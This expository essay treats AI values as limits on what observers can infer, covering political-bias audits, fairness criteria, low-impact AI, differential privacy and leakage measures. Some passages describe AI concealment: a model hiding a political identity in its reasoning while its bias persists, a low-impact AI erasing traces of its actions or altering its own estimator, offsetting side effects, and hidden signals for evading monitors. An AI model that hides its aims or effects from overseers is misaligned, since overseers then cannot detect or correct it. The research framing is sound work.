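# Specifying model values as constraints on what an observer can infer

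## What it means to state a value as a limit on inference

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the sentences, called character traits, that the company has used to train its language models since early 2024. One commits the model to answering questions so that someone "could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". The models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure gives each response a number called a reward, and the model is adjusted to make high-reward responses more likely. Here, the reward is higher the closer a response comes to the trait.

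Most rules for language models describe conduct. For example, Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, and anybody can check whether a conversation follows that rule by reading it. The sentence about conservatives and liberals instead limits what a third party, the "someone", can work out, without naming any act that the model should perform or avoid. This is an inference constraint, a requirement that an observer who sees a model's outputs cannot guess some fact more accurately than a stated limit allows.

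### The general form

To write such a constraint down, a developer has to choose a secret *S* (the fact that must stay unguessable), a class *V* of observers, and a small margin ε. The constraint is then that no observer in *V*, seeing the model's outputs *Y*, guesses *S* much better than chance:

$$\Pr[f(Y)=S]\;\le\;\text{chance}+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every observer } f \text{ in } V$$

Chance accuracy is the highest accuracy an observer can expect without looking at the outputs. If half of a chatbot's users are women, chance accuracy for guessing a user's gender is 50%. If 80% are men, always guessing "man" is right 80% of the time, so an observer who scores 80% does no better than chance. Leakage is the amount by which the best observer in the class beats chance.

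The observer can be a person, but more often it is a classifier, a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. Developers usually train a classifier on labeled examples, but they can also give a language model written instructions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used the second method. Two language models acted as judges, each seeing only an assistant's answer without the surrounding conversation, and labeled the answer as taking a position, refusing to take one, or presenting some view as the reasonable default. An answer saying that both sides have merit and that the assistant wouldn't pick one counted as a position if the assistant presented this as its own view, though another auditor might well have called it neutral.

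Three secrets matter most for language models. The first is the model's own stance. Someone asks a chatbot whether the city should cap rents and tries to tell from its careful answer which way it leans. The second is the group a user belongs to. A woman and a man ask how to negotiate a higher salary, in messages identical except for the first name, and a stranger who reads only the two replies tries to tell which went to whom. Sex is a protected attribute here, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it, as it does for race or age. The third is a hidden goal. A shopper asks for a headphone recommendation, and someone has trained the assistant to favour one brand.

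People want different things in these cases. Many would accept a chatbot that has a political leaning but never shows it, as they accept a newsreader who votes. In the salary case, people want the user's sex to make no difference to the advice, and an observer's failure to guess the sex from the advice is evidence that it made none. For the shopper, a goal that nobody can find is the worst outcome. An auditor's failure to find one is reassuring only if the search would have found such a goal had there been one.

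The meaning of "chance" depends on what the observer is trying to infer. Users differ from one conversation to the next, so an experimenter can count how often an observer guesses a user's group correctly. A given model's stance stays the same across conversations, so to measure how much the model reveals about it, the experimenter needs either many models with different leanings or an account of what the observer believed before reading anything.

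### How it differs from a rule about behaviour

An inference constraint applies to the whole spread of a model's outputs, and no answer breaks it by itself. Even "I am a liberal" leaks nothing if the model tells liberal users that and conservative users the opposite. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, ran something close to this experiment. They put 220 contested questions to six language models and first made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for each side in turn, and two other models scored how strongly every text backed one side or the other, from −4 to +4. The pull of the requested side averaged 3.87 out of a possible 4. The pull of the side the model had chosen for itself was close to zero. Those essays are about as partisan as an essay can be, and a reader learns nothing from their strength about which side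 the model had picked. (Their wording might still give something away; the judges scored only direction and strength.)

A chatbot could add "critics disagree" to most of its answers on one side of an issue and to few on the other. Each answer would pass any rule about tone, but an observer who compared them would see which side the chatbot favors. Anthropic therefore tests with pairs of prompts that differ only in the side they take, and compares the answers.

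Whether a constraint holds also depends on the observer. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), several language models assessed political statements in writing. Removing the models' names from the prompts did not make the texts anonymous, because GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" so regularly that it served as a fingerprint. A reader who sees that phrase once will not recognize the model, but a classifier trained on a few hundred labelled texts may identify it from little more than the phrase.

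What an observer sees matters as much as the observer's skill. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was told to answer as a Democrat or a Republican and wrote out its reasoning before answering. With plain instructions, the reasoning mentioned the political identity in 18% to 89% of cases, depending on the condition. With an added instruction to hide the identity, the figure fell to zero, but the bias in the answers persisted. An observer who saw only that reasoning would have concluded that the model was unbiased. The claim that "nobody can tell" can therefore be checked only once *V* is specified, including what its members read and what they already know.

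An inference constraint places no condition on what happens inside the model. To produce an answer, a language model computes long lists of numbers that represent the text internally. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a fact from those numbers; a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of them. Pradhan and colleagues labelled each prompt by whether the user's stated lean agreed with the side the model had chosen earlier, and trained linear probes to recover that label. Their most informative case is Ministral 14B, which matched the user's lean on public policy almost perfectly, so its replies revealed almost nothing about its own side. The probe recovered that side with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53.

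A probe may find information that the model never uses, but the same study offers some evidence that models do use their own side when replying. The researchers found the direction in the internal activations that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and pushed along it against the model's own side. In two of the three models whose internals they could access, this reversed the replies when the user was describing a decision and leaning one way. Qwen's average went from +1.29, towards its own side, to −1.76. The same push left the commissioned essays as faithful to the request as before. So the model computes its side in both settings, but that side drives the text only when the user is describing a decision. The probe may partly track a general assistant persona, and a model's "side" here means what it picks when forced to pick, which need not be a belief.

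The most important comparison for inference constraints needs no probe. When users brought policy questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B, roughly 88% of each model's replies gave no verdict, so a test on the advice alone cannot separate the two. When forced to choose on the same questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Sonnet on 4%. Sonnet comes close to having nothing to find, whereas Muse is a case of concealment because it has strong positions that observers cannot find by reading its advice.

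### Low-impact AI: a world with no sign of the machine

The idea of controlling a machine through what an observer could infer is older than chatbots. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, started from the worry that a very powerful AI could turn a dull goal into a disaster. Shutting down the internet, for instance, is one way to filter spam. Rather than list everything such an AI must not do, they wanted one general brake: the world should look much the same whether or not the AI ever ran. They wrote the AI's overall goal as

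$$U = u - \mu I$$

where *u* is the task, *I* is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. They put an upper bound on *u* and none on *I*, so that no success at the task could pay for an unlimited impact.

The comparison needs a definite meaning for "never ran", so they define it using a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The signal gets through in the *on* case and is blocked in the *off* case. In the terms used above, the secret is whether the signal got through, and the "output" is the entire later state of the world.

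Physics makes a literal reading hopeless, because any act at all rearranges particles everywhere in its future. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare probabilities. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits, votes differently and tips a close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it from knowing that the AI was on, so it should not count. One way to make this exact is to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to take the largest shift in probability over all combinations *w* of their values:

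$$I=\max_{w}\,\bigl|P(w\mid \text{on})-P(w\mid \text{off})\bigr|$$

The authors acknowledge in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could seize control of the world and then set all those quantities to whatever values it liked. They hoped the penalty would take effect before the AI got that far.

Their other main definition is an inference constraint almost word for word. Take a Londoner of the nineteenth century of whom no record whatever remains. If nobody today, with all the evidence there is, can tell whether this person existed, the person's impact was surely low. Applied to the AI, the test looks at a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, and the ideal is that everything in the slice is exactly as probable given *on* as given *off*. An unlimited reasoner with all the data might always spot some trace, however, so they soften the test. Feed that reasoner a random sample of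 the slice and find the smallest fraction at which the evidence is expected to favour one case over the other by more than ten to one. A machine that remade the world would show up in a sliver of the data. (A bigger fraction means a fainter trace, so the penalty has to fall as this number rises; put straight into the formula for *U*, as the paper has it, the sign comes out backwards.)

An AI under such a constraint can comply by doing very little, or by doing a great deal and then removing the traces. Armstrong had addressed this problem in an earlier blog post, *Reduced impact AI: no back channels*. He wrote that the AI might hide its effects from any human examiner, and that there might be no humans left to examine them. He therefore proposed a hypothetical examiner, a smarter version of the AI itself, with almost unlimited time and memory to study a slightly noisy record of every particle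 in the slice. The real AI has to estimate what that examiner would conclude.

A commenter replied that the AI could "run amok for 49 years" and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong answered that the AI would then have to rebuild half a century of art and engineering, create people with false memories, and replace the light that had already left for other stars. It could catch that light with mirrors around the solar system, but it would then have to hide the mirrors. The commenter suggested breaking up a comet into a dust cloud that would screen the Earth from view for 49 years, and Armstrong said he would have to think about it.

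Using an ideal observer is sound as far as it goes. An AI may find it much easier to hide its effects from a human inspector than to avoid causing them. With an ideal observer, the easiest way to leave no trace is to do hardly anything, so having no detectable effect is nearly the same as having no effect. But nobody can run this test, because the observer doesn't exist. The AI computes the penalty from its own estimate of what the observer would find, and Armstrong and Levinstein list an AI that alters its own estimator among the known problems. By contrast, the classifiers and auditors that examine today's language models can run their tests, but a model may be able to get past them.

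Without exceptions, the constraint would also make the AI useless, since a helpful answer is evidence that the AI ran. Armstrong and Levinstein exempt one chosen message by comparing *on* and *off* worlds in which the same message came out. Only that message is then allowed to reveal that the AI ran. The exemption does not reduce any danger from the message's contents.

Armstrong also tried to use uninformativeness to detect staged obedience. *Restrictions that are hard to hack* (2015) describes a child told to play quietly, who knows that the parent looks in at midnight and is silent only for the two minutes around it. An observer could infer the rule from that behaviour, but could not tell when the check comes by watching a child who plays quietly all evening. Armstrong proposed requiring that an observer find it very hard to deduce a restriction from the AI's behaviour. He soon added a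 note that the method didn't seem to work as stated, and in the comments he called it "very wobbly".

Other researchers found that penalising differences from an untouched world encourages a kind of cover-up they call offsetting. In *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was, or paints every car pink and obscures people's vision so that they don't notice. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, produced a small version in simulation. An agent whose task was to take a vase off a conveyor belt did so, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Their remedy compares each step with doing nothing from that moment on. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*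 (2021), this removes every incentive to offset, including useful ones such as closing a door that the agent has opened, and the problem remained unsolved. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the field as typically penalising departures from a baseline, often one in which the agent does nothing. These methods measure a distance between two states of the world, and their definitions no longer refer to an observer.

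## Choosing the secret, the observer and what may be revealed

An inference constraint for a language model needs an exemption like Armstrong and Levinstein's, usually a much larger one. A chatbot that answers a factual question correctly may seem to support whichever party likes the answer, and a stranger who reads good advice about pregnancy can infer something about the person who asked for it. The permitted information, *R*, is what the outputs may reveal without breaking the constraint, and it is the hardest choice to get right when writing one.

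The other choices resemble those that privacy researchers face. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork writes that treating privacy rigorously requires specifying what counts as a failure, how powerful the adversary is, and what the adversary knows from other sources. For a language model, this means making five decisions besides *R*.

The secret has to be one of a fixed list of possibilities, because otherwise a guess can't be scored. "Political stance" is too vague, since it could mean the party the model would vote for, its position on rent control or its place on a left–right scale. A model's answers may reveal its position on rent control without giving any hint of the party.

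The observer class *V* fixes how skilled the guesser may be, and adding observers to it can only make the constraint stricter.

The writer also has to state what the observer sees. Suppose an observer can guess a user's sex from one reply with 56% accuracy. If each reply gives an equally strong, independent hint, an observer who guesses from each of 101 replies to the same user and takes the majority answer will be right about 89% of the time. A limit on single replies therefore gives little protection to a user with a long history. An observer may also see the model's internal states. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, rely on a standard result that processing data cannot add information about a secret. So if no observer of any kind could find the secret in the internal states, none could find it in text computed from those states alone. The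 same isn't true when the limit covers only simple observers, because the model's later computation may turn a fact they couldn't read into one they can.

The observer's background knowledge, *K*, matters just as much. A colleague who knows that only one woman on the team is negotiating her salary needs far less information from the reply to infer the secret than a stranger does. The last decision is what limit ε to set, and whether it applies to one reply or to everything a user ever receives. A limit of zero is easy to specify, but no finite test can confirm that a model meets it.

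### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Fairness researchers worked out what follows from different choices of *R*, mostly for programs that accept or reject people. Take a model that approves or refuses loans. The output *Y* is its decision, the secret *S* is the applicant's group, and *R* is the true answer to the lender's question, namely whether this person would repay. Most of the criteria that researchers have proposed come down to one of three statements, which must hold for all groups *a* and *b* and all values *y* and *r*:

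$$\begin{aligned}
\text{independence:}\quad & P(Y=y\mid S=a)=P(Y=y\mid S=b)\\
\text{separation:}\quad & P(Y=y\mid R=r,S=a)=P(Y=y\mid R=r,S=b)\\
\text{sufficiency:}\quad & P(R=r\mid Y=y,S=a)=P(R=r\mid Y=y,S=b)
\end{aligned}$$

Under independence, or demographic parity, the decision tells an observer nothing about the applicant's group. Nothing is exempt, so the permitted information is empty.

Under separation, an observer who already knows whether the applicant would repay learns nothing more about the applicant's group from the decision. An observer who doesn't know this may still learn something about the group from the decision, but only because repayment is correlated with group. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced this criterion as equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

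Sufficiency concerns a different guess, about whether the applicant will repay. It requires that, once an observer has seen the decision, learning the applicant's group doesn't improve that guess. This doesn't limit what the decision reveals about the group, so a score can satisfy sufficiency while revealing the group completely. Sufficiency is still relevant because accurate predictors tend to satisfy it without being designed to, and it conflicts with the other two criteria.

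Now suppose each group has 100 applicants. In group 1, 50 would repay (a base rate of 0.5), and in group 2, 30 would (a base rate of 0.3). In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay (the true-positive rate) and 20% of those who would not (the false-positive rate).

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 30 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 24 |
| Approved but would not repay | 10 | 14 |
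| All approved | 50 | 38 |
| Share of the approved who would repay (precision) | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Separation holds by construction. Independence fails because the selection rates are 0.50 for group 1 and 0.38 for group 2. An observer who sees only the decisions and guesses "group 1" after each approval and "group 2" after each refusal will be right for 50 + 62 of the 200 applicants, or 56%, compared with 50% by chance. Sufficiency also fails, because approved applicants from group 1 are lower risk than those from group 2.

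Suppose the observer also learns who would repay. Guessing "group 1" for those who would and "group 2" for those who wouldn't is right for 50 + 70 of the 200, or 60%. Separation ensures that the decisions cannot improve on that figure. A perfectly accurate lender's decisions would also let observers reach 60%, so this model's mistakes make its decisions reveal less about group membership than knowing who would repay does.

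### Why one system cannot have all three

The conflict between these criteria became a public argument over COMPAS, a commercial program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found a failure of separation, because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, defended the program by a form of sufficiency, replying that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

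Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is a group's base rate, PPV is precision, FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of actual positives that the program misses. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot match on both false-positive and false-negative rates unless the program never makes a false-positive error. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at least one error rate had to differ wherever precision was equal.

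The equation also gives the size of the effect in the loan example. Suppose the lender raises precision in group 2 to 0.80, to match group 1, and still approves 80% of those who would repay. The false-positive rate in group 2 then has to fall to about 0.086, while it stays at 0.2 in group 1. People in group 2 who would not repay would then be less than half as likely to get a loan as those in group 1 who would not repay.

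Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for numerical scores. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 turn out positive. Without calibration, a decision-maker who knows the groups has a reason to treat people with equal scores differently. They also required that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

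Somebody therefore has to give something up. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), equal precision tends to matter more to the decision-maker, while equal error rates may matter more to the applicants.

Independence is the most expensive of the three when base rates differ. For a yes-or-no question, it can hold together with separation only if the output carries no information about the true answer. Zhao and Gordon calculated its minimum cost in accuracy:

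$$\text{error}_1+\text{error}_2\;\ge\;|p_1-p_2|$$

The proof uses the fact that a group's error rate is at least the gap between its approval rate and its base rate. For example, a lender that approves 40 people in a group where 50 would repay must reject at least ten who would have repaid. Independence requires both groups to have the same approval rate *q*, so their error rates are at least |*q* − 0.5| and |*q* − 0.3|. These add up to at least 0.2 for any *q*.

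A lender who knew exactly who would repay could still choose how to divide the errors between the groups. Approving 40 people in each group gives each an error rate of 0.1. Approving 50 in each gives group 1 no errors and group 2 an error rate of 0.2. Whatever algorithm the lender uses, at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference in base rates. If the approval rates may differ by 0.05, the lower bound on the sum of the two error rates falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Because the bound counts both groups equally, a lender with few customers in group 2 could make all its errors there and still report a low overall error rate.

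None of this depends on the state of technology, but better models change which exceptions apply. A model that gets every answer right satisfies both separation and sufficiency, but it violates independence whenever the base rates differ. Perfect accuracy is increasingly realistic for language models that answer factual questions.

### Ten factual questions

Someone asks a chatbot ten factual questions, each with two possible answers. On every question, supporters of side A usually believe one answer and supporters of side B the other. A's usual answer is correct on seven questions and B's on three, so an accurate chatbot agrees with A on seven of the ten. A reader who judges chatbots as they judge people will conclude that it supports A.

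The loan arithmetic applies here if we treat each side's beliefs as a group of ten claims, with truth in place of repayment and endorsement in place of approval. The base rates are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Independence requires the chatbot to endorse as many of A's claims as of B's. If it answers every question, it must give false answers to at least two of the seven on which A is right, which leaves each side with five endorsements. Each false answer is an error about one of A's claims and one of B's, so the error rate is 0.2 for each side, and the two rates add up to exactly 0.4, the difference in base rates. The chatbot could instead withhold answers, but it would have to decline four of those seven questions, leaving three endorsements on each side.

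A constraint conditional on the true answers requires neither. Under this constraint, the chatbot must endorse true claims at the same rate whichever side they come from, and likewise for false claims. Ten correct answers satisfy it.

Both ways of reaching independence break that constraint. With two false answers, the chatbot endorses five of A's seven true claims and all three of B's. With four refusals, it endorses three of A's seven, and all the refusals are on questions where A is right. If a chatbot is adjusted to look neutral to readers who count its endorsements, readers who check which claims are true will think it supports B.

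The accurate chatbot revealed nothing about any leaning of its own, because an accurate chatbot that leaned toward B would have given the same ten answers. The reader who took it for a supporter of A made a mistake, based on experience with people, whose beliefs about facts often follow their politics. A developer who wants to avoid even that mistaken impression has to include such readers in *V*, and the chatbot will then have to answer some questions falsely or not at all.

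### Who decides what is true

Independence is practical to audit because it requires no answer key. An auditor only has to count endorsements, and people from either side can repeat the count. Independence is also the natural version for questions that have no true answer, such as whether a city ought to cap rents, because there is no truth to condition on. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

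However, a lender can easily equalize approval rates without treating groups equally. It could choose applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, while approving the same share of both. The second group would then default more often and get a bad reputation for it.

Separation avoids the false answers, because a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies it even when base rates differ. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) gives this as the motivation for equalized odds. But whether a classifier satisfies separation depends on what counts as the true answer. In research on criminal justice, the true answer is often whether the police arrested somebody again. Police don't catch everyone who commits a crime, and they don't watch every neighborhood equally closely. A program that predicted arrests perfectly would satisfy separation with respect to arrests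 but might violate it badly with respect to crimes.

A political answer key has the same weakness. If the people who write it lean toward A, they may mark some of A's doubtful beliefs as true, and a chatbot that repeats those beliefs will pass. Whoever writes the constraint can also make *R* too broad. Suppose an employer knows that few people in one group have a degree, and requires one for a job that doesn't need it. The employer can treat everyone with the same education alike and still exclude most of that group. Similarly, a constraint could let a chatbot's outputs reveal anything that follows from "the quality of the arguments" while letting the model itself grade that quality.

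It seems best to treat three kinds of question differently. Where both sides accept some source as settling the matter, a developer can condition on the truth, and a biased answer key would be easy to spot. For questions of value, the developer should require independence. Disputed facts, such as the effect of a higher minimum wage on employment, fall in between. For these, the permitted information can be a description of the evidence, including the disagreement among researchers, rather than a verdict. Someone still has to write that description, so the developer should publish it where people can object.

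### Why privacy research gave up the absolute version

The strictest choice is to allow nothing to be revealed and to assume nothing about what the observer knows. In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed roughly this for published statistics. Under his proposal, access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it.

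Statisticians treated this as a goal more than a rule. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), written by a group of American officials working with Dalenius, adopted his definition of disclosure. It also warned that removing all risk would curtail or even end the release of statistics, so agencies had to judge how much risk to accept.

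Dwork then proved that no useful database can achieve Dalenius's aim. Suppose that a person's exact height is a secret, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little about her height by itself, but combined with the database it gives her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

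The general proof constructs a fact of this kind for almost any database. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives the proof in full. A useful database gives its users answers they could not have predicted. Somebody who knows those answers converts them into a random-looking string of bits, *r*, and writes the secret as a string *y* of the same length. The adversary receives *y* with a bit flipped wherever *r* has a 1. Without the database, this is as uninformative as random bits. With it, the adversary can compute *r*, flip the same bits back and read the secret. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent the attack as long as they stay roughly right, because the construction can include an error-correcting code.

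Dwork and Naor conclude that the obstacle is "usefulness itself". An encrypted message can be useful to its recipient and meaningless to an eavesdropper because only the recipient has the key. A public database has no such key, and the legitimate user and the adversary may be the same person. Dwork and Naor admit that their adversary is arguably contrived. They take the result to mean that any limit on disclosure has to account for background knowledge, not that limiting disclosure is hopeless.

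A public chatbot is in the same position. Suppose a brother and sister share an account, and a neighbor knows the sister has a job offer in Leeds. Any helpful reply about moving to Leeds lets the neighbor infer which sibling asked. The model can prevent this only by being unhelpful, and it may have no evidence that there is a brother.

Dwork's replacement, differential privacy, limits what one person's participation can add. Let *M* be a program that answers questions about a database, with some randomness in its answers. Take any two databases *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ only in that one of them contains one extra person's record. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible outputs,

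$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in O]$$

With ε = 0.1, one person's presence makes any output at most about 10.5% more likely. An observer who knows every other record, and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Gross's is included, can be at most 52.5% sure either way after seeing the output. This limit holds however much computing power the observer has, so *V* can include everybody.

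A program can achieve this by adding random noise, scaled to the largest change that one person could make to the answer. One person can change a count, such as the number of people with diabetes, by at most one. At ε = 0.1, the average size of the noise is about ten people, which hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but is larger than a count of six.

Harmful disclosures can still happen. Somebody who knows about the two-inch difference can learn Gross's height from the Lithuanian average, but staying out of the database would not have protected her. The guarantee also weakens for groups, because the factor for *c* people is *e* to the power ε*c*. For 50 people at ε = 0.1 that is about 148, which is practically no protection. Dwork intended this, since the point of the database is to publish facts about large groups.

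In *Statistical Disclosure Control via Information Theory* (2017, revised December 2025), Wu, Xia and He object that the relative version loses its justification when people's data depend on one another. If a man withdraws his genome from a database, his brothers' genomes still reveal much of it. As a remedy, Wu and colleagues return to Dalenius's approach. The US Census Bureau's use of formal privacy methods in 2020 renewed the debate. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) compares three approaches: absolute limits on disclosure risk, limits on how far an observer's beliefs may shift, and the comparison behind differential privacy. None of the three can satisfy every criterion on the paper's short list.

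For a chatbot, the relative version means holding the request fixed, changing only the secret and comparing the replies. Paired prompts do this when the secret is the user's group. The reply about Leeds passes if the model would have given the brother the same advice in response to the same message. The comparison also avoids much of the trouble with answer keys, because most requests have the same correct answer whoever sends them. When the correct answer depends on the group, as with the dose of some medicines, the writer has to add that difference to *R*.

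### The template

A written constraint can use the same idea by changing the baseline. Instead of chance, it compares the observer with one who has the same background knowledge and the permitted information but has not seen the outputs:

$$\Pr[f(Y,R,K)=S]\;\le\;\max_{g\in V}\Pr[g(R,K)=S]+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } f \text{ in } V$$

If *R* and *K* are empty, the baseline is chance again. In the loan example, with *R* empty, the decisions raise an observer's accuracy from 50% to 56%. When *R* is whether the applicant would repay, accuracy is 60% with or without the decisions, and the leakage is zero.

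For the salary advice, a developer might write that no classifier trained on up to 10,000 labeled replies, which sees one reply and knows the user's profession, may guess the user's sex more than two percentage points better than such a classifier could from the profession and the request with the name removed. For political stance, the observers might be readers recruited from both parties, who see answers to 100 questions and know which company built the chatbot, and the permitted information might be a published list of true answers. With slots in place of the particulars, the requirement reads:

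> No observer in [observer class *V*] who sees [the outputs or internal states covered] and already knows [background knowledge *K*] may guess [secret *S*] more than [limit ε] better than the best observer in that class could using only *K* and [permitted information *R*].

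## Measuring how much an observer can learn

A limit on leakage applies to the best observer in a class, but a developer cannot try every observer in that class. When the secret has only two possible values, a formula gives how well the best possible observer would do.

### The best guess from one output

Let $P_a(y)$ be the probability of output *y* when the secret has value *a*, and $P_b(y)$ the probability when it has value *b*. An observer who knows both should guess whichever value makes the observed output more likely. Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures: the observer's accuracy on cases where the secret is *a*, and on cases where it is *b*. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so

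$$\text{best balanced accuracy}=\frac12\sum_y\max\{P_a(y),P_b(y)\}=\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

$$\text{where}\quad \mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_y|P_a(y)-P_b(y)|$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical, and 1 when no output can occur under both values of the secret.

In the loan example, the lender approves 50% of group 1 and 38% of group 2. The approval rates differ by 0.12, as do the refusal rates, so TV is 0.12 and the best balanced accuracy is 56%. Counting applicants gave the same figure earlier, but the formula also shows that no observer can do better.

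Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives this ceiling for programs that try to tell human writing from AI writing. A better program can get closer to the ceiling but never above it, because some texts could have come from either source. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that a designer can query an AI system to learn how it writes but has no such access to every human writer. Inference constraints often avoid this difficulty. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot reveals a user's sex can use paired prompts to sample its responses to both male and female users.

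Plain accuracy can miss leakage when the groups differ in size. Suppose 80% of applicants come from group 1 and each group's approval rate stays the same. Group 1 then makes up 84% of the approved and 76% of the refused, so an observer's best guess is always "group 1". That guess is right 80% of the time with or without the decisions, so plain accuracy shows no leakage even though the lender approves the groups at different rates. The best balanced accuracy is still 56%.

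The ceiling also depends on how the observer gets the outputs. Someone reading a finished text has only that text, but an interrogator can choose each question based on the last answer. Schnell shows that the best adaptive strategy reveals at least as much as any fixed list of questions, and sometimes much more. A chatbot that reveals nothing on 100 published questions may therefore still reveal something on a question written after reading those answers.

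### Information that an observer can use

Mutual information is a second measure, and it does detect the leak in the 80% case. It is the amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the secret, in bits:

$$I(S;Y)=H(S)-H(S\mid Y)$$

Here *H* is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and less for a biased one. With groups of equal size, the lender's decisions carry about 0.011 bits of information about the applicant's group, out of a possible 1. With 80% of applicants in group 1, the decisions carry about 0.007 bits out of a possible 0.72.

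According to *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019), mutual information corresponds to an attacker who can keep guessing indefinitely, and accuracy to one who gets a single guess. The two measures can give very different results when the secret has many possible values. For example, suppose the secret is a random 64-bit number. One program prints the whole number in one run out of eight and otherwise prints nothing, while another always prints the first eight bits. Both leak eight bits on average, but an attacker with one guess succeeds 12.5% of the time against the first program and about once in 72 quadrillion attempts against the second. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli and Palamidessi, 2020) estimates a broader measure that also covers attackers with other goals and capabilities. For a secret with two values, such as which side a chatbot favors,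 the natural case is an attacker with one guess.

Total variation and mutual information both assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Suppose a company encrypts a chatbot's replies and an eavesdropper sees only the encrypted text. With unlimited computing power, the eavesdropper could break the encryption, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the user's sex as the original replies, even though it looks random to anyone who can't break the encryption.

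Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced a measure that distinguishes these cases, called V-information. Each observer *f* in the class *V* assigns a probability to every possible value of the secret. The penalty is 1 bit if the true value got a probability of 50%, 2 bits if it got 25%, and so on. V-information is the reduction in the lowest average penalty that any member of the class can achieve, once the observers may look at the output:

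$$I_V(Y\to S)=\min_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f(S)\bigr]-\min_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f(S\mid Y)\bigr]$$

V-information equals mutual information if *V* contains every possible function. If *V* contains only ordinary text classifiers, encrypted replies have almost no V-information about the user, and decrypting the replies restores it.

Ordinary text can hide a fact in the same way without any encryption. A chatbot might open half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and end half of them with an offer of further help. In replies to women, "Sure" always goes with the offer and "Certainly" never does. In replies to men, the pattern is reversed. An observer who compares the opening with the ending can always tell the user's gender, but one who checks only openings or only endings does no better than chance.

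Researchers now also apply the measure to models' internal representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about a label but encode it so nonlinearly that little of it is usable.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with any score the user of the measure cares about, partly because probabilities from different language models can't be compared reliably. The paper uses the resulting measure to define a "steganographic gap" between readers who can and cannot decode a hidden message. If the score is accuracy, the measure is the leakage in the template at the end of the last section.

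### How small leaks add up

An observer who guesses the secret correctly 52% of the time from one answer has learned very little, but a majority vote over many such guesses, like the one over 101 replies in the last section, can be much more accurate. The table gives the approximate result when the answers are independent and the observer is equally accurate for both values of the secret.

| Accuracy on one answer | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 2,500 answers | 10,000 answers |
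|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 54% | 62% | 69% | 84% |
| 52% | 66% | 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 56% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

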